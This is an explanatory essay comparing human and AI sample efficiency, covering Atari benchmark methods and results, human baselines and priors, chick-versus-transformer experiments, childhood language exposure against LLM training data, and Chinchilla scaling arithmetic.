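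The way each game starts matters because the console's emulator has no randomness of its own. The same moves from the same start always produce the same game, so an agent can do well by memorising a long sequence of button presses. A person's timing is too imprecise for that. DQN's designers made the agent do nothing for a short, random time at the start, and others have started agents from positions reached in human games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that evaluation methods had come to vary widely. It introduced "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes ignores the agent's new move and repeats its last one, so the agent has to react to what is on the screen. Nearly a decade later, *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* still tests its agent on Atari without sticky actions.

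Researchers also disagree about how to average over games. The agent in *Simulus* (2025), which also learns a model of each game, averages 164.5% but beats the human score in only 13 of 26 games. Its scores in *Boxing* (778%) and *Breakout* (511%) contribute about 50 points of that average. The median is less sensitive to such games, but it does not reflect how well an agent does at its best games or how badly it does at its worst. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* recommends reporting both the mean and the median.

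A newer compromise is the interquartile mean. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) pools the scores from five training runs on each of 26 games, drops the top and bottom quarters, and averages the rest. This stops *Boxing* from dominating the result, but it also drops the games an agent can't play at all, which may interest a forecaster most.

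### What the players were trying to do

DQN's designers clipped its rewards during training, replacing every gain in score with +1 and every loss with −1, because scores vary so much between games that one learning rate would not otherwise have suited them all. DQN therefore learned to maximise the clipped rewards rather than the score, but researchers judge agents trained this way on the full score. Five 10-point targets bring such an agent five times as much reward as one 200-point target, though the single target is worth four times as many points. Many agents still train on clipped rewards, including Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero.

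People also play for reasons other than points. DQN's critics listed other goals a person could adopt in *Frostbite*: getting the lowest possible score, beating a friend by a small margin, finishing each level at the last moment, or teaching someone else to play. A person can switch to any of these with little or no practice, whereas DQN would need retraining. A player who leaves to explore the next room loses points but hasn't learned any less, like the mice that kept exploring the labyrinth after they had found the water.

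Motivation is therefore a contextual variable here, as it is in animal experiments. Tsividis and colleagues addressed it by paying each player $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 based on their score. The bonus made points matter more to the players, but it doesn't show how hard they tried.

### Atari 100k

In 2019, the researchers behind an agent called SimPLe introduced a test that gives agents about as much practice as the tester had. Atari 100k allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. The agent's chosen move lasts for four frames and the console shows 60 frames a second, so the budget is

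100,000 × 4 ÷ 60 ≈ 6,667 seconds, or about 1.85 hours

SimPLe learns to predict the next frames of the game from the current ones and the agent's move. PPO, one of the algorithms from the Pong comparison, then trains on the predicted frames. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) lists SimPLe's mean score as 33% and its median as 13%. Both are low, but much better than standard algorithms achieved on the same budget.

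Kielak suspected that the standard algorithms had not been tested fairly. SimPLe's researchers had compared it with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, which they said they had tuned for sample efficiency, but they did not disclose the settings. SimPLe generated at least 800,000 simulated steps for every 6,400 real ones, so its player could learn from about 126 times as many steps as it took in the real game. Rainbow normally updates its network once every four steps. Kielak raised this 32-fold, to eight updates after every real step, and changed a few other settings to suit the short run.

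The retuned Rainbow beat SimPLe in 13 of the 26 games and lost in the other 13. It beat the earlier tuned version in all 26. Based on the per-game scores in Kielak's table, SimPLe has the higher mean (37% against 29%) and Rainbow the higher median (20% against 10%). Rainbow trained within 24 hours on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

Kielak concluded that SimPLe's advantage had come from the extra updates and not from its model of the game. The result shows that an agent can reach this level without a model, but the two agents did well at different games. SimPLe scored almost three times as many points as Rainbow in *Crazy Climber*, so the model may have helped there. Kielak also chose eight updates because that number gave the best results, which gives Rainbow a small advantage if the choice was based on the same 26 games. Still, changing a few settings was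 enough to erase the apparent lead of a far more complicated method.

### EfficientZero and later agents

EfficientZero was the first agent to pass the human baseline on Atari 100k, with a mean of 194.3% and a median of 109.0%. DQN had reached 220% and 96% with 500 times as much data. EfficientZero is based on MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to search. Before each move, MuZero imagines many sequences of moves, explores the promising ones further, and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Ye and colleagues found that MuZero did poorly on so little data, and made three changes:

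1. **More feedback for the model.** MuZero's model learned only from rewards and from estimates of how good each position and move was. EfficientZero's model also predicts an internal description of the next screen, and learns by comparing it with the description of the real one. This gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.
2. **Total reward over several steps.** It is easy to see that a motionless Pong player will miss the ball, but hard to predict on which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero predicts the sum of the rewards over a stretch of play, so it doesn't have to get the exact timing right.
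3. **Fresh estimates for old games.** The agent played its stored games when it was worse. EfficientZero uses its current model to re-estimate how good the stored positions are.

The table shows several later agents alongside SimPLe and EfficientZero. Schwarzer and colleagues, who designed BBF, reported the BBF figures in 2023. Evaluation settings varied between agents, so small differences mean little.

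| Agent | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 33% | 13% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 194% | 109% |
| BBF | 2023 | 225% | 92% |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | 146% | 37% |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 157% | 71% |

DIAMOND and DyMoDreamer learn a model of the game but do not search before each move. EfficientZero V2 does search, and in July 2025 *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* named it the best agent on the test.

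BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") doesn't use planning. It uses a large network, makes many updates per step, and periodically resets part of the network to keep it from overfitting to its limited experience. In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five copies of BBF by averaging their estimates of how good each move was. With two updates per step, the interquartile mean rose from 84% for one copy to 96% for five. A single network of about the same total size scored 72%, so the gain did not come from size alone.

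The five copies needed about eight times as much computation as one. BBF's published interquartile mean is higher still, at 104.5%, from a single copy making eight updates per step. Quadrupling the updates would probably take less computation than running five copies. Feigenbaum and colleagues did not have the resources to test their agent at that rate, but they expect it would improve too.

Some entries also benefit from their designers' knowledge of particular games. In *Freeway*, the player scores only by getting a chicken all the way across a busy road, which an agent making random moves will almost never do. DreamerV3 scored zero, while the human scored 30. *DyMoDreamer* scored 6.4 with a workaround inspired by an earlier agent's, using a fixed rate of random moves in this game.

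*Code to Control* (2026) uses a language model to write programs that play the games. These programs scored higher than PPO trained for 100,000 steps in all six games tested, and reached +18 out of 21 in *Pong*. As in the Pong comparison, PPO is a weak baseline after so few steps. The language model also has prior knowledge from pretraining that PPO lacks. The result is useful to anyone who needs a good player quickly, but it doesn't show that the system learns more from each step.

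*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) measured how many frames an agent needs to reach the human baseline, whereas Atari 100k measures the score after a fixed amount of play. Its agent, MEME, beat the baseline in all 57 games of the full Atari set within 390 million frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57. That is about 1,800 hours of play per game for MEME, nearly a thousand times the Atari 100k budget. The improvement over Agent57 ranged from 9-fold in *Road Runner* to 721-fold in *Skiing*, with a median of 35-fold.

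MEME and EfficientZero are both described as sample-efficient, but they address different problems. Kapturowski and colleagues argue that a budget as small as Atari 100k's encourages researchers to concentrate on games where rewards are easy to find. The 26 games in the test don't require advanced exploration or memory, so a median above 100% on them is weak evidence of how well an agent would play the other 31.

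### Whether imagined practice counts

EfficientZero's two hours count only the time it spent playing, not its training on the stored play. It made 120,000 updates, each based on 256 stored positions, so it used each of its 100,000 real steps about 307 times on average. DQN used each frame about eight times. SimPLe's simulated practice would have taken about 230 hours per game at normal speed.

One participant in an online discussion of EfficientZero compared its training to that of a person who plays chess against a computer for 15 minutes, until the rules are clear, and then sits in a chair for 8,000 years playing games in their head. It would be true to say that this person became good at chess after 15 minutes of play, but misleading as a comparison with ordinary players. A comparison of a brain's learning method with an algorithm's should therefore count the imagined games too. The participant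 added that AlphaZero's tens of millions of games against itself would remain an important fact about how it learns even if it had needed only a hundred real games to discover the rules.

Others replied that only real experience is scarce, while a simulated mistake uses just a little electricity. They argued that if machines can learn more than people from imagined practice, that is a real advantage and their scores should not be adjusted for it. One participant estimated that EfficientZero's training, about seven hours on four graphics processors, cost roughly $3.50 per game, less than a tester would earn in two hours.

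They also objected to the analogy because EfficientZero alternates between real and imagined play, so real games keep correcting its model. A chess player who had never seen an *en passant* capture could not include it in imagined games, but would eventually come across it by continuing to play real opponents. Kielak makes the related point that SimPLe's simulated steps can contain no more information about the game than the real steps they are based on.

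Brains may do something similar. The hippocampus, a region involved in memory, replays recent experience during rest and sleep, but nobody knows how much practice that amounts to. Counting an agent's replayed steps but not a person's biases the comparison against the agent. So does ignoring the person's decades of life before the first game, since EfficientZero starts from random weights.

*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* would count frames used for modelling or planning in an agent's training total. But a combined total hides the number of real frames, which matters most for robots. Reporting real steps, simulated steps and updates separately is better. EfficientZero's count of real steps supports the claim that an algorithm can reach a professional's two-hour level in about two hours of play, but not the claim that it gets as much as a brain does out of each thing it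 sees, because the brain's total is unknown.

### Reporting a human baseline

The human scores in these comparisons measure different things:

| | DQN's tester | Tsividis and colleagues' players | World records |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per game | 1 | 18 to 71 | 1, out of everyone who tried |
| Practice | About 2 hours | A curve over 15 minutes | Not measured |
| Score reported | Average of about 20 episodes | Best so far | Best ever |

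Papers on agents now report the uncertainty in the agents' scores more carefully than they used to. Feigenbaum and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals and plot the share of runs that pass each possible score. But the intervals treat the human score as exact. Suppose that people with two hours of practice average 1,000 points in a game where random play earns nothing. An agent that also scores 1,000 would get 67% of the human score if the tester scored 1,500, and 200% if the tester scored 500. With only one tester, nobody can tell whether the agent's percentage is too low or too high. Adding more games doesn't solve the problem, because someone who is unusually good at one Atari game is probably good at others.

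A better baseline for Atari 100k would use dozens of players who are new to each game and give them 1.85 hours of practice. They would then play under the same time limit as the agents, and researchers would average their scores the same way as the agents' scores. The researchers would also report how they recruited, instructed and paid the players, and publish every player's learning curve along with the table of random and human scores. Readers could then see what share of players an agent beats after any amount of practice, without assuming that one person was typical. Designers of tests that count actions instead of points, such as ARC-AGI-3, also have to decide whose play to use as the standard.

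## What humans already know when they start a new game

Someone who has never played *Frostbite* still expects things to fall, expects separate shapes to be separate objects, and knows that games have goals. A network that starts from random weights has none of this. Researchers have measured how much this knowledge helps by hiding the cues that people's priors rely on, by building similar priors into a machine, and by giving newborn animals and networks the same things to look at.

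### Disguising a game

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues designed a small platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing the reward or the shortest route to the door. They recruited 120 new players online for each version. The players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but didn't know what the goal was.

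| Version | Minutes | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
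| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks all over the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Players also needed about three minutes when the researchers turned the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversed the arrow keys.

The pictures helped partly by showing players what to do first. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but when plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players did.

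Dubey and colleagues rank the priors by how much worse players did without them. The idea that distinct objects are worth exploring mattered most, followed by the expectation that things that look alike behave alike. The meanings of objects and their affordances (the actions they allow, such as standing or climbing) came next, and knowing how to work a particular object came last. The researchers point out that infants acquire this knowledge in roughly the same order, from a basic notion of objects at two months to telling a step from a cliff at about 18 months.

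The ranking is less secure than the times suggest, because the versions of the game that tested the top two priors each hid two things. The game with decoys also had plain blocks, and the game with mismatched platforms also had textured space. Plain blocks alone added 2.5 minutes to players' times, and including decoys added another 3.4. Textured space alone added 2.9 minutes, and mismatching the platforms added another 2.9. The four effects are therefore similar in minutes, but as ratios the top two priors have the smaller effects. Plain blocks multiplied the time by 2.4 and textured space by 2.6, while decoys and mismatched platforms multiplied it by a further 1.8 and 1.6. All four priors clearly matter, but the experiment can't show which matters most.

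The redrawn games might also have been harder to see. To check, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on disguised versions of a smaller game, since no agent they tried could handle the full one. The agent earned extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict. Hiding the objects, their meanings or their affordances made no significant difference to its performance, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things looked different. They attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image and so treats similar-looking patches alike. The agent therefore had one of the priors on their list before it had learned anything.

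In a pilot study with the smaller game, people finished in about 3,000 inputs when the pictures made sense and 6,500 when they didn't, while the agent took about 4 million either way. By this rough estimate, disguising the pictures cut the human lead from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. People needed 20 minutes for the hardest version of the full game, which is about 60,000 inputs at the same rate of roughly 3,000 a minute. That is less than a sixtieth of what the agent used on an easier game.

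This estimate may overstate how well people did, because many players quit the hardest version before finishing. But it suggests that a large gap remained after the visual cues were removed. The players still had working vision, a memory for places, the expectation that things fall, and a lifetime of experience solving problems. The researchers themselves struggled when they also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even though they had played a previous version hundreds of times. The study shows that how fast people learn depends heavily on priors, but not that people without priors would learn as slowly as the agent, since nobody can run that experiment.

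### When prior knowledge doesn't help

Priors can also make people miss things. Dubey and colleagues built another game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. The 30 people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent making random moves earned almost four times as much reward. The players had no reason to suspect the empty space contained anything, so this is weak evidence that people learn poorly, but it does show that a prior that saves time in most games can reduce their reward in an unusual one.

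In *Frostbite*, knowing what the objects were made no measurable difference to players' scores in their first game. In their 2017 Atari study, Tsividis and colleagues blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams so that players could see the objects but not identify them. These players averaged 417 points in their first game, compared with 356 for people who saw the normal screen, a difference that chance could easily explain. Reading the manual first raised the average to 1,848, and watching a video of a good player raised it to 1,144.

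This may not conflict with the plain-blocks result, because the water, ice floes and igloo stayed recognisable in the blurred game, and the comparison covers only the first attempt. The games also differ in how well everyday knowledge applies. A bird in *Frostbite* shoves the player along, which players are unlikely to guess from real birds, while the key in Dubey and colleagues' game opens a door. Recognising an object helps a player more when the game's designer has followed convention closely.

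Some AI systems now rely on the meanings of objects too. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) describes an agent that uses a model pretrained on images and text to choose which of its stored experiences to learn from. The researchers changed only the pictures given to this model, for example by drawing keys as lava. The agent itself still saw the original task, but it learned more slowly and succeeded less often.

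### An agent that starts with objects and goals

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent (EMPA), which begins with some of what people know. EMPA assumes that a game consists of objects in classes, that objects change each other only by touching, and that all objects of a class follow the same rules. It allows for objects that chase or avoid others. It also assumes that the player wins or loses when the number of objects in some class reaches zero, as when the last diamond disappears.

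For games with ten classes of objects, these assumptions leave more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possibilities, so identifying one game takes about 125 bits. EMPA gives all of them the same starting probability. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, its prior knowledge consists entirely of ruling out other games.

The agent works in a loop:

1. **Model.** EMPA scores each possible set of rules by how well it predicts events. If the rules account for a collision, the collision gets a probability of 1 − ε, and otherwise it gets ε, a small number. If ε were 0.01, one collision would shift the odds between a right rule and a wrong one by a factor of 99.
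2. **Explore.** EMPA tries to bring together any two classes that it hasn't yet seen touch. Ten classes make 45 pairs, so a few dozen collisions can reveal most of the rules.
3. **Plan.** It uses the likeliest rules as a simulator and searches 1,000 or more imagined states for a route to a win or to an informative collision. It favours states that complete part of a goal or bring the necessary objects closer together, and drops states that contain nothing new.
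4. **Act and check.** It follows the plan until events depart from its predictions, and then plans again.

The researchers tested EMPA on 90 games, which they made by varying 27 basic ones. Each game had four to six levels. They also recruited 300 people to play six games each, so 20 people played each game. People and machines all played with plain coloured blocks, which didn't show what the objects represented. People still generally finished within 1,000 actions, which suggests that they can learn quickly without that information.

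Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency as

(levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken)

This formula penalises unfinished levels twice, since winning half as many levels in the same number of steps gives a quarter of the score. EMPA was more efficient than people in roughly two-thirds of the games, and within a factor of ten of people in 79 of the 90. DDQN, a refinement of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. On average, Rainbow did no better than DDQN.

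DDQN was not set up to be a serious rival, and the researchers say they did not intend it as one. Its rate of random moves fell from 100% to 10% over the first 100,000 steps, so about 99% of its moves were still random after 1,000 steps, when most people had finished. Schedules that reduced random moves faster did worse overall. DDQN had to learn from an image, while EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, including which one was the player and which were walls. The games paused while EMPA planned, for up to 24 hours per game, but kept running while people thought. The games' designers had written them in the same description language that EMPA uses for its hypotheses, so those hypotheses usually included the true rules. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work elsewhere.

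They also removed parts of EMPA to see what each contributed. When occasional random moves replaced deliberate exploration, EMPA failed at many games. Removing the planner's subgoals, its preference for getting closer to them, or its rule for dropping familiar states also left EMPA unable to solve any level of some games. These weakened agents still had all of EMPA's assumptions about objects and rules, so those assumptions alone don't produce human speed. A learner also needs to know how to use them, and Chollet would count that as part of its intelligence. They never removed the assumptions about objects, which exploration and planning both depend on.

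### Whether priors explain human speed

Together, the two studies suggest that human speed at games may come mostly from priors, and that explaining it may not require brains to have a far better learning rule. People become much slower when their priors no longer apply, and an agent with similar priors learns about as fast as people do using Bayesian inference and search, both well-known methods. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap 1*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the disguised games to argue that efficient learning is largely "a property of the representations you arrive with".

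A reader cited EMPA in support of the essay, and another replied that EMPA isn't a deep learning system and so provides no evidence about deep learning. EMPA still supports the argument about people, which requires only that some ordinary method reach human speed when it starts with the right assumptions, as EMPA does in these games. But the objection is right about the size of the gap, because we can't credit the whole thousandfold difference between EMPA and DDQN to priors. The two also differ in inputs, exploration, planning and learning rule, and EMPA's rule lets it nearly rule out a hypothesis after a single collision.

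More recently, *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested deep networks that acquired their priors through pretraining. The study gave 12 games of the same kind to eight language models trained to reason in writing before they answer. The models received the colours and positions of the objects as text, along with general hints about how such games work. They had to work out each game's rules as they played, without any change to their weights. The study compared the models with 32 people who had played in a brain scanner.

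The main measure was how many steps a player took to win a level for the first time. The researchers calculated how far each system's distribution of steps was from the human one, on a logarithmic scale where zero means identical. The best model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, scored 0.28 and EMPA 0.49, while DDQN scored 3.07 and EfficientZero V2 3.22. Seven of the eight language models were closer to people than EMPA.

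That comparison has a serious flaw. A level that a player never wins has no first win to count, so a player that wins only the easy levels will look quick. The smallest model won only 11% of its levels, against 64% for EMPA and 75% for people, yet it was closer to human speed than EMPA was. DeepSeek V3.2 is better evidence, because it won 65% of its levels and was also closer to human speed than EMPA was. Once they had won a level, the language models were slower than people, taking a median of 45 to 88 steps for each further win, compared with 32 for people and 34 for EMPA. Some of them repeated their first winning route exactly, even after writing down a shorter one.

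A pretrained network can learn these games about as quickly as a hand-built agent, which partly answers the objection about deep learning. Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for what the models had learned in training. Some of the games come from a public competition, so their rules may have been in the training data.

It also does not address the harder half of the disagreement. In the discussion of the LessWrong essay, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that a comparison of teenage drivers with self-driving systems should count the teenager's earlier life. But he argues that no existing general algorithm could take 18 years of varied experience and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If he is right, strong priors explain why people learn a new game quickly, but not how they acquired those priors from so little experience. The essay gives a probability of about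 60% that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but neither side can cite a test of its view.

### Chicks and networks in the same chamber

To test fairly how learners acquire priors, researchers need a learner whose whole visual history they know. Newly hatched chicks nearly meet this requirement, because they can walk on their first day and researchers can control everything they see. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) compared chicks with vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small patches and learn which patches to relate to each other.

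The chick data came from an earlier experiment, which *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The 35 chicks hatched in darkness, and each spent its first week alone in a chamber with two screens. The only object it saw was a virtual one, on one screen at a time, rotating back and forth through 60 degrees. Young chicks become attached to the first conspicuous thing they see, a process called imprinting. In the second week, the screens showed this object on one side and an unfamiliar one on the other, from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new. A chick passed a trial by spending more time with its own object. The chicks recognised the object from the new angles as well as the familiar one.

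To train the networks, the researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what a virtual animal would see as it moved around. In the 2023 study, they trained transformers on 80,000 of these images, going through them 100 times. The transformers also learned to recognise the object from new angles, so they did not need a more varied visual environment than the chicks had for this task. Pandey and colleagues found the same for convolutional networks. The networks that learned from the timing of images also tended to succeed and fail at the same angles as the chicks.

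The transformers saw far fewer distinct images than a chick could have, but they used each one many times, so how well the amounts of experience matched depends on whether repeats count. At ten images a second, the pace the timing-based transformers assume, 80,000 images last a little over two hours. A hundred passes through them last 222 hours, compared with 168 hours in a chick's first week, including sleep. The virtual animal also had no visible body, and its movements only sampled the views a chick could have had, whereas a real chick chooses where to look.

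The chicks and the networks differed more in how they were tested than in how they were trained. After training, the researchers froze each network and fitted a simple classifier to its internal descriptions of the images, using labelled examples of the two objects. The chicks had no labels. When the 2023 study used a method without labels, the accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The labelled test shows that a network's descriptions contain enough information to tell the objects apart, but not that the network could use this information unaided, as a chick does when it walks to the right screen.

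Networks that had to choose actions as well as process images have done worse. In a related test, reinforcement learning agents with a built-in curiosity reward were trained in virtual chambers and developed preferences resembling imprinting, but they remained far worse than chicks at recognising objects. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, all the chicks that had seen one object against one background could recognise it against new ones.

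The transformers also had priors, though fewer than convolutional networks. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first and then larger and larger regions, so its structure already resembles a visual system. A transformer can relate any patch of an image to any other from the start. But its designers chose the patches and trained it to produce similar descriptions for images less than a third of a second apart and different descriptions for images further apart. That builds in the assumption that the world changes slowly. The object on the screen turned about six degrees in a third of a second, so the network learned to group slightly different views. A chain of such links can connect views that look nothing alike.

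Transformers have fewer priors than convolutional networks, and in one case this made them more like chicks. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* reports that chicks raised with line drawings instead of normal objects failed to learn to recognise objects. Transformers also failed, while convolutional networks with the same timing-based objective learned to do it from the line drawings. The shared failure is better evidence that chicks and transformers learn similarly than a shared success would be.

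Before birth or hatching, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina and help to organise the visual system, so even a chick kept in darkness until it hatches has a visual system that is already partly organised. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) argue that this makes it difficult, if not impossible, to compare brains and machines accurately, because the brain has had training that the machine lacks. They therefore trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated retinal waves, using settings for chicks.

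Before this training, the transformers grouped objects by colour and had no particular sensitivity to edges. Afterwards, their early layers responded to the orientation of lines, later layers grouped objects by shape, and each layer drew on a wider area of the image than the one before, as in newborn animals. Some knowledge that looks innate could therefore be learned before birth. But an animal inherits the mechanism that generates the waves, so part of its prior may be training data that its own body produces.

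## A childhood's data against a language model's training data

Researchers can control everything a chick sees in its first week, but not everything a child hears while learning to talk, so comparisons of children with language models start from estimates. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who wrote *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years, at 16 waking hours a day, that makes

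2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

Patel rounds this to 200 million. At the low end of his range for leading models, 10 trillion tokens, a model gets 50,000 times as much language as the person. At 100 trillion, it gets 500,000 times as much. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, but a millionfold difference would require 200 trillion tokens.

### Where the word counts come from

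*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates upper and lower bounds on the number of words a child hears, because complete records are rare. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, and a child who hears little speech gets about 100,000. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year.

| Words of language | By age 5 | By age 20 |
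|---|---|---|
| Little talk | 6 million | 30 million |
| A lot of talk | 60 million | 200 million |
| A lot of talk and heavy reading | – | 400 million |

Frank compared these figures with models trained on 0.5 to 3.6 trillion tokens and found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude. Meta has since reported about 40 trillion tokens for one of its Llama 4 models. That is 100,000 times what the heavy reader gets by age 20, and 1.3 million times what the person who heard little talk gets. The elevenfold rise from 3.6 trillion tokens came from companies training on more text, not from models becoming worse at learning.

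The headline ratio therefore doesn't measure sample efficiency, because it states no level of performance. A leading model's training text covers dozens of languages, computer code, law and medicine, and nobody learns all of that from 200 million words. (The units differ too, but an English word averages only about 1.3 tokens, which hardly matters next to a factor of 100,000.)

### Counting what a child sees

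Children can also see and touch the dog when someone says "dog". Frank lists this sensory experience among the possible reasons they learn so efficiently. Patel estimates that counting it would raise a person's total by adulthood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens.

Counting the data in bits can reverse the gap, so that the child receives more than the model. In 2006, researchers who had recorded from guinea-pig retinas estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Two eyes see much the same scene, so this calculation assumes that together they send 1.2 times as much distinct information as one. Over the roughly 380 million waking seconds in 18 years, they would send about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ bits. If text carries one bit per letter and a token is four letters long, 40 trillion tokens hold 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, about 1/28 as many.

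| What counts as data | Person by 18 | Model | Model ÷ person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 200 million words | 40 trillion tokens | 200,000 |
| Language and senses, in tokens | 10 to 100 billion | 40 trillion | 4,000 to 400 |
| Vision against text, in bits | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.035 |

Changing what counts as data changes the ratio by a factor of more than five million. None of these counts is clearly right. Counting visual bits treats every morning's view of the same kitchen as new data, and it compares a child's vision with text alone, although leading models now train on images too. Counting words leaves out everything that shows a child what the words refer to.

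Patel replies that blind people and deaf people miss a great deal of sensory input but are as intelligent as anyone else. Vision probably supplies most of the bits that reach the brain, so if intelligence depended on how many bits arrive, blindness would severely impair it. Deafblind people are even stronger evidence against the sensory explanation, because they lack both main channels and still develop general intelligence.

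This is strong evidence that the sheer volume of sensory data doesn't explain human intelligence, but weaker evidence that language alone would be enough. Blind children still learn about shapes, distances and causes by touching things and moving around, and a small amount of such experience may supply most of the benefit. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words. That may be true of someone who has few people to sign with, but a child of fluent signers is surrounded by language that counts of spoken words don't include.

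### What a genome can hold

Another defence of the models is that evolution gave people a long training run before birth. Frank describes two versions of this idea. Infants may be born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events, or with brains structured to acquire it quickly.

Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, which allows a whole byte for each of about 3 billion letters. DNA has only four letters, so two bits each are enough, and the total is nearer 0.75 gigabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, in a network), Patel's rough figure for today's leading models, takes up 10,000 gigabytes at two bytes each. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Even if the genome described nothing else, it would provide only

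6 × 10⁹ bits ÷ 10¹⁴ synapses = 0.00006 bits per synapse

So evolution can't have stored the strengths of individual connections. Patel suggests that it instead found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the measures of error that learning tries to reduce. A genome has room for the brain's general layout, the rules by which connections change, and rewards such as the pleasure of eating or of satisfying curiosity. An engineer makes a similar kind of choice when picking a convolutional network over a plainer design, and this isn't called pretraining because the weights still start out random.

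The genome is still a prior, and a short description can express a powerful one. In the button game, ten bits of advance knowledge changed the odds a thousandfold. A genome can also specify a source of training data, such as the waves of activity in the retina before birth. Patel's argument refutes the idea that children inherit a trained model, but they may still inherit a better ability to learn. If they do, their advantage over language models is real, and part of it comes from the learning algorithm.

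### How much data a larger model would save

The brain is also much larger than a leading language model, if one synapse counts as one parameter. By Patel's figures it is 20 times as large, and larger models learn more from each token. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a model called Chinchilla, contains a formula for estimating how much more. It gives a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token:

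L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The A term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the B term is the extra loss from having too little data. The researchers fitted the formula to more than 400 models and got α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

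Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds the best split by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. The result is equivalent to

αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ

At that point the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. If the data term is 1, the two terms add up to 1.82. In an infinitely large model the parameter term vanishes, so the data term can rise to 1.82 without changing the loss. Because the data term is proportional to 1/D⁰·²⁸, the amount of data can fall by a factor of

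1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel gives the figure as about 10. He estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient, so he concludes that they must be on a different scaling curve. A brain also isn't infinitely large, and according to the same formula, making a compute-optimal model 20 times bigger would cut the data it needs by a factor of only about 4.5.

The saving from infinite model size depends only on the two exponents, and better estimates of them don't change it much. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original researchers had stopped their fitting procedure too early and rounded the published constants too coarsely. Their corrected exponents give a saving of about sevenfold. The fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which used a different collection of web text and set both exponents to the same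 value, 0.353, gives about the same saving. If the exponents are equal, they would have to be as low as 0.1 for the saving to reach a thousandfold.

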